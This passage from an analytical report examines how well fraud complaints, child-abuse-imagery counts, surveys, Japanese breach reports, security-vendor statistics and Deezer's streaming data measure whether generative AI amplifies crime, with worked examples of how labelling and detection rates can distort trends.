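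The companies' own interests could also affect what they publish. A report about dangerous users can make a model look powerful and its maker look responsible, and WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who complained that the press repeats Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them. But admitting that criminals used its product is embarrassing for a company, so it could also be tempted to publish too little.

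Outsiders can check some of this, such as the Bolivian government's denial. But they can't check how many accounts a company missed, or how it decided that a particular user was a criminal and not a security researcher.

Misuse of open-weight models hardly appears in these reports, because no company keeps logs of what people do on their own computers. Criminals also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and for ways to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI linked another group it had banned to an influence campaign that Anthropic later exposed. Each company sees only part of such an operation. If more attackers move to the cheap open models that the NCSC mentions, companies could report less misuse while the total rises.

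The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals misuse models 10,000 times a year and investigators find 1% of the cases. If the investigators improve and find 2% the next year, the number of recorded cases rises from 100 to 200, even though the amount of misuse is the same.

Even a complete record of misuse would not measure how far generative models amplify harm. A list of 100 successful frauds that used cloned voices, for example, would not show how many would have succeeded without cloning.

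Details of a case, such as the Arup employee's suspicion before the video call, sometimes help show what criminals would do without a model. Another way to find out is to interview people who have worked for them, as Gressel and colleagues did in their research on scam compounds.

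## What crime figures and victim surveys show

If generative models make crime much more common or more damaging, national crime totals should eventually rise, although few of those totals record which tools criminals used. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, individual cases of AI-enabled fraud, blackmail and fake sexual imagery are well established, but systematic data on how common and serious they are remains limited.

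### Fraud complaints in the United States

The Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from victims of online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These complaints involved losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Of the complaints, 22,364 (about 2%) are labeled "AI Related", and they account for $893 million, or about 4%, of the losses.

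A complaint gets this label if it refers to artificial intelligence. This usually requires the victim to know or suspect that the criminals used AI, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to go unlabeled. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising industry, considers an undercount almost certain.

The label may also cover frauds that mention AI but in which nobody used a model, such as a fake fund that promises profits from an AI trading program. This could be one reason why investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or about 71%, of the AI-labelled losses. The FBI points to generated videos of celebrities and to software that lets a scammer hold thousands of different conversations.

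Investment fraud of all kinds cost victims $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between the two figures as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most investment frauds used no AI. An FBI operation provides better evidence that victims are unaware. In 2025 it warned 3,780 people that they were being defrauded, and PPC Land reports that 78% of them hadn't known, so they couldn't have reported it.

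Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, such as calls from someone posing as a grandson. The true figure is probably higher, because victims who never learn that the voice was cloned may not mention AI. But it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to match the AI-labelled losses from investment fraud.

The FBI didn't label complaints as AI-related before 2025, so it has no trend for AI-related fraud, but it does have trends for each type of crime. The AI shares below are rough because the FBI's breakdown by type leaves out about 40% of the AI-labelled complaints.

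| Type of crime | Complaints in 2023 | Complaints in 2025 | Change | AI-labelled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating government officials | 14,190 | 32,424 | +128% | 0.8% |
| Investment fraud | 39,570 | 72,984 | +84% | 6.0% |
| Card and cheque fraud | 13,718 | 18,774 | +37% | 0.7% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 17,823 | 23,159 | +30% | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | +15% | 0.5% |
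| Phishing | 298,878 | 191,561 | −36% | 0.4% |

Some of the growth probably comes from causes that affect many crimes at once, including a greater willingness to report them. If models were the main cause, the crimes with the most AI-labelled complaints should have grown fastest. Investment fraud fits this pattern, but impersonation of officials grew faster with a much smaller share of AI-labelled complaints. Card and cheque fraud also grew by more than a third, although a chatbot is less obviously useful for it.

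In business email compromise, fraudsters pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money, as happened at Arup. Reported losses from this crime were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, even though cloned voices and well-written emails should make it easier.

Phishing is among the crimes that models most clearly make cheaper to commit, but phishing complaints fell. Reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million, so the average loss per complaint went from about $63 to about $1,130. Phishing may have become more effective, or people may have stopped reporting emails that didn't fool them. The way people file complaints may also have changed. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose nearly 17-fold in the same two years while the total fell, which is hard to explain by anything criminals did.

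Losses were already growing quickly before criminals had today's models. They grew about 2.5-fold from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. From 2023 to 2025 they grew about 1.7-fold, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, though the increase in dollars was larger. The arrival of generative models has no visible effect in these figures. Growth might have slowed more without the models, but the figures can't show whether it would have.

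Victims never report most losses to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that the true total for 2025 was $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's totals by a fixed factor. If so, its estimate adds no information about AI's share.

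### A label can rise while the crime falls

The FBI's figures for 2026 will allow the first comparison between years, and a large increase in AI-labelled complaints would be easy to misread. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals use AI in fewer frauds in the second year, but that news coverage makes victims more likely to suspect it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported frauds that used AI | 200,000 | 180,000 |
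| Share of these victims who mention AI | 10% | 20% |
| Complaints labelled correctly | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| Complaints labelled by mistake | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| All AI-labelled complaints | 22,000 | 40,000 |

The labelled total rises by 82% although AI fraud falls by 10%. Conversely, labelled complaints could fall while AI fraud grows if fakes become so good that fewer victims suspect them.

### Images of child sexual abuse

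The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a non-profit organisation, finds images of child sexual abuse online and gets them removed. Its own analysts assess the material, so its counts of AI-made images don't depend on what victims noticed. But the figures for 2025 support very different headlines:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-made images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
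| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-made videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| All confirmed reports, with or without AI | 291,730 | 311,610 | +7% |

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) published the 14% figure in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) and the 154% figure in *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) cites the 26,385% increase, which is so large because the IWF had found only 13 such videos the year before.

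These figures are consistent. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* explains that a report may contain web addresses, images or videos, so one report can hold far more material than another. The figures also imply that the number of AI-made still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,590, in the year when videos multiplied.

The most likely explanation for the rise in videos is that video generators improved and offenders started using them, though a few large finds may have contributed. Better detection can't plausibly explain it, because if there had been as many videos in 2024, analysts would have had to miss all but one in 265 of them. The AI-made videos are also more extreme. According to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 65% fell into the most serious category under British law, compared with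 43% of the others.

AI-made material still appeared in only about one in 635 confirmed reports. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) cites campaigners who say that AI-made material contributed to record levels of abuse material, but it accounted for only about 300 of the 19,880 reports added since 2024. The true share may be higher. YJLC notes that AI-made images are often hard to distinguish from photographs, so analysts may count some of them as real, and will do so more often as the generators improve.

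### Asking people directly

Neither the FBI nor the IWF can count how many people have been depicted in fake nude pictures. The FBI notes that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from asking for help. In 2025 it received only 355 AI-related complaints of any kind from people aged 17 or younger. A girl whose classmates are sharing a fake picture of her is more likely to tell a friend, or nobody, than to contact the FBI.

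A survey of a representative sample can include victims who never complain to anyone, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. "Has anyone made a fake nude picture of you?" misses victims who haven't found out. "Do you know anyone this has happened to?" usually produces a much higher percentage, because it can count one well-known case at a school hundreds of times. Both questions are reasonable, but a difference between their results is not evidence of a trend.

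Surveys also need large samples to measure rare harms. If 20 out of 1,000 teenagers say that somebody has made such a picture of them, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. If 30 out of 1,000 say so the next year, the apparent increase of 50% could be due to chance.

The same problem limits Edelman's poll, which found no detectable rise in cyber incidents. It can rule out a very large increase but not a modest one. The poll also ended in September 2026, just before the most striking increase in any official count of computer crime that year.

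### Japan's data breaches

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to the commission's preliminary figures in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies made fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that they made 303 reports in September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. The daily average therefore rose from between three and four in that year to ten in September and 52 in early October.

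Breach reports can increase much faster than attacks because many companies keep customer data with the same cloud provider, and a single break-in can affect all of them. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on one such service, KARTE, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, this attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

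But smaller counts rose too. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) lists 193 reported incidents in October, 138% more than in September. A survey by the MM Research Institute counted 237 cases in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses, which had fewer than ten a month until the summer. Repeated reports of single attacks may therefore exaggerate the rise, but they probably don't account for all of it.

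AI's role in the increase is much less certain. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI tools, which are good at finding weaknesses in systems. A company that discovers its customer list for sale may never learn whether the thief used a model. Breaches are also dated by when they are discovered, so a July break-in can appear in October's figures, and news of one breach may prompt other companies to check their own systems. The timing does match British and American warnings about automated attacks that autumn, so AI is a plausible cause of some of the increase, but nobody has measured how much.

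### Percentages from security companies

Companies that sell protection against cyberattacks often publish growth rates without the numbers behind them. ComplexDiscovery repeats two such rates: identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and the amount of data stolen by major ransomware groups rose by nearly 93%. Readers can't tell from these rates how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or whether the attackers used AI. Growth rates also depend heavily on the starting number, as the IWF's 13 videos show.

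A security company also counts only the attacks its own products detect. If it gains 20% more customers and its software detects 10% more of the attacks on each of them, its count rises by 32% (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32), even though no customer faces more attacks. Its customers may also differ from other companies, for example because they bought protection after an attack. And the company has a commercial reason to publish the most alarming percentage it can.

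These figures can still give an early warning, but they would be evidence of a trend only if they came with the number of attacks, the number of customers and a definition that stayed the same.

### Songs without listeners

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used software to detect AI-generated songs since the start of 2025. It couldn't have relied on listeners' complaints to find them, because 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey it commissioned from the polling company Ipsos failed to tell generated songs from one made by a human.

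Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026. The figure in January 2025 was 10,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide. On peak days in 2026, generated tracks made up more than half of all new tracks. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically use automated accounts to play tracks and collect royalties, which leaves less money for other musicians.

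Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer are now fully* generated gives earlier figures, from September 2025, which make it possible to separate the fraud from the audience:

| | September 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tracks received per day | Over 30,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Their share of all streams | About 0.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Fraudulent part of those streams | Up to 70% | Up to 85% (figure for 2025) |
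| Fraudulent streams of generated tracks, as a share of all streams | About 0.35% | 0.85% to 2.55% |
| Genuine streams of generated tracks, as a share of all streams | About 0.15% | 0.15% to 0.45% |

The last two rows use the highest fraud rates, so they are only approximate. In these rows, fraud with generated tracks appears to have at least doubled, while genuine listening may not have grown. Counting uploads would therefore greatly exaggerate how much generated music people hear, just as counting the Iranian campaign's comments would greatly exaggerate how much people read them, since hardly anyone did.

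Generated tracks have a small audience partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. They might find more listeners on a service without such rules. Deezer also excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, so much of the attempted theft fails. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it has some interest in making the problem look serious.

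### More AI-made harm or more harm

A rise in AI-made harm is not amplification if people have only switched tools. Deezer's figures can't rule this out because they exclude fraud using music that people recorded themselves.

| Harm | Part linked to AI | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material found by the IWF | Clear rise in videos, fall in still images | Small rise in reports, almost none of it due to AI |
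| Streaming fraud on Deezer | Clear rise | Cannot be judged |
| Fraud losses reported to the FBI | No earlier figure | Clear rise, which began before ChatGPT |
| Phishing complaints to the FBI | No earlier figure | Fall |
| Cyber incidents among US adults, June to September 2026 | Not measured | No detectable rise |
| Data breaches reported in Japan | Probably some, but not measured | Clear rise |
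| Sexual fakes of adults and classmates | Surge on X in January 2026 | Cannot be judged from complaints |

Japan's breaches are the strongest candidate for nationwide amplification, because the total jumped within weeks, just as attackers elsewhere were adopting automated tools. Fraud is harder to judge, because even a large effect could go undetected. If a model had added 5% to American fraud losses in 2025, victims would have lost about $1 billion more, but the increase would not have stood out in a total that has grown by at least 20% every year since 2020.
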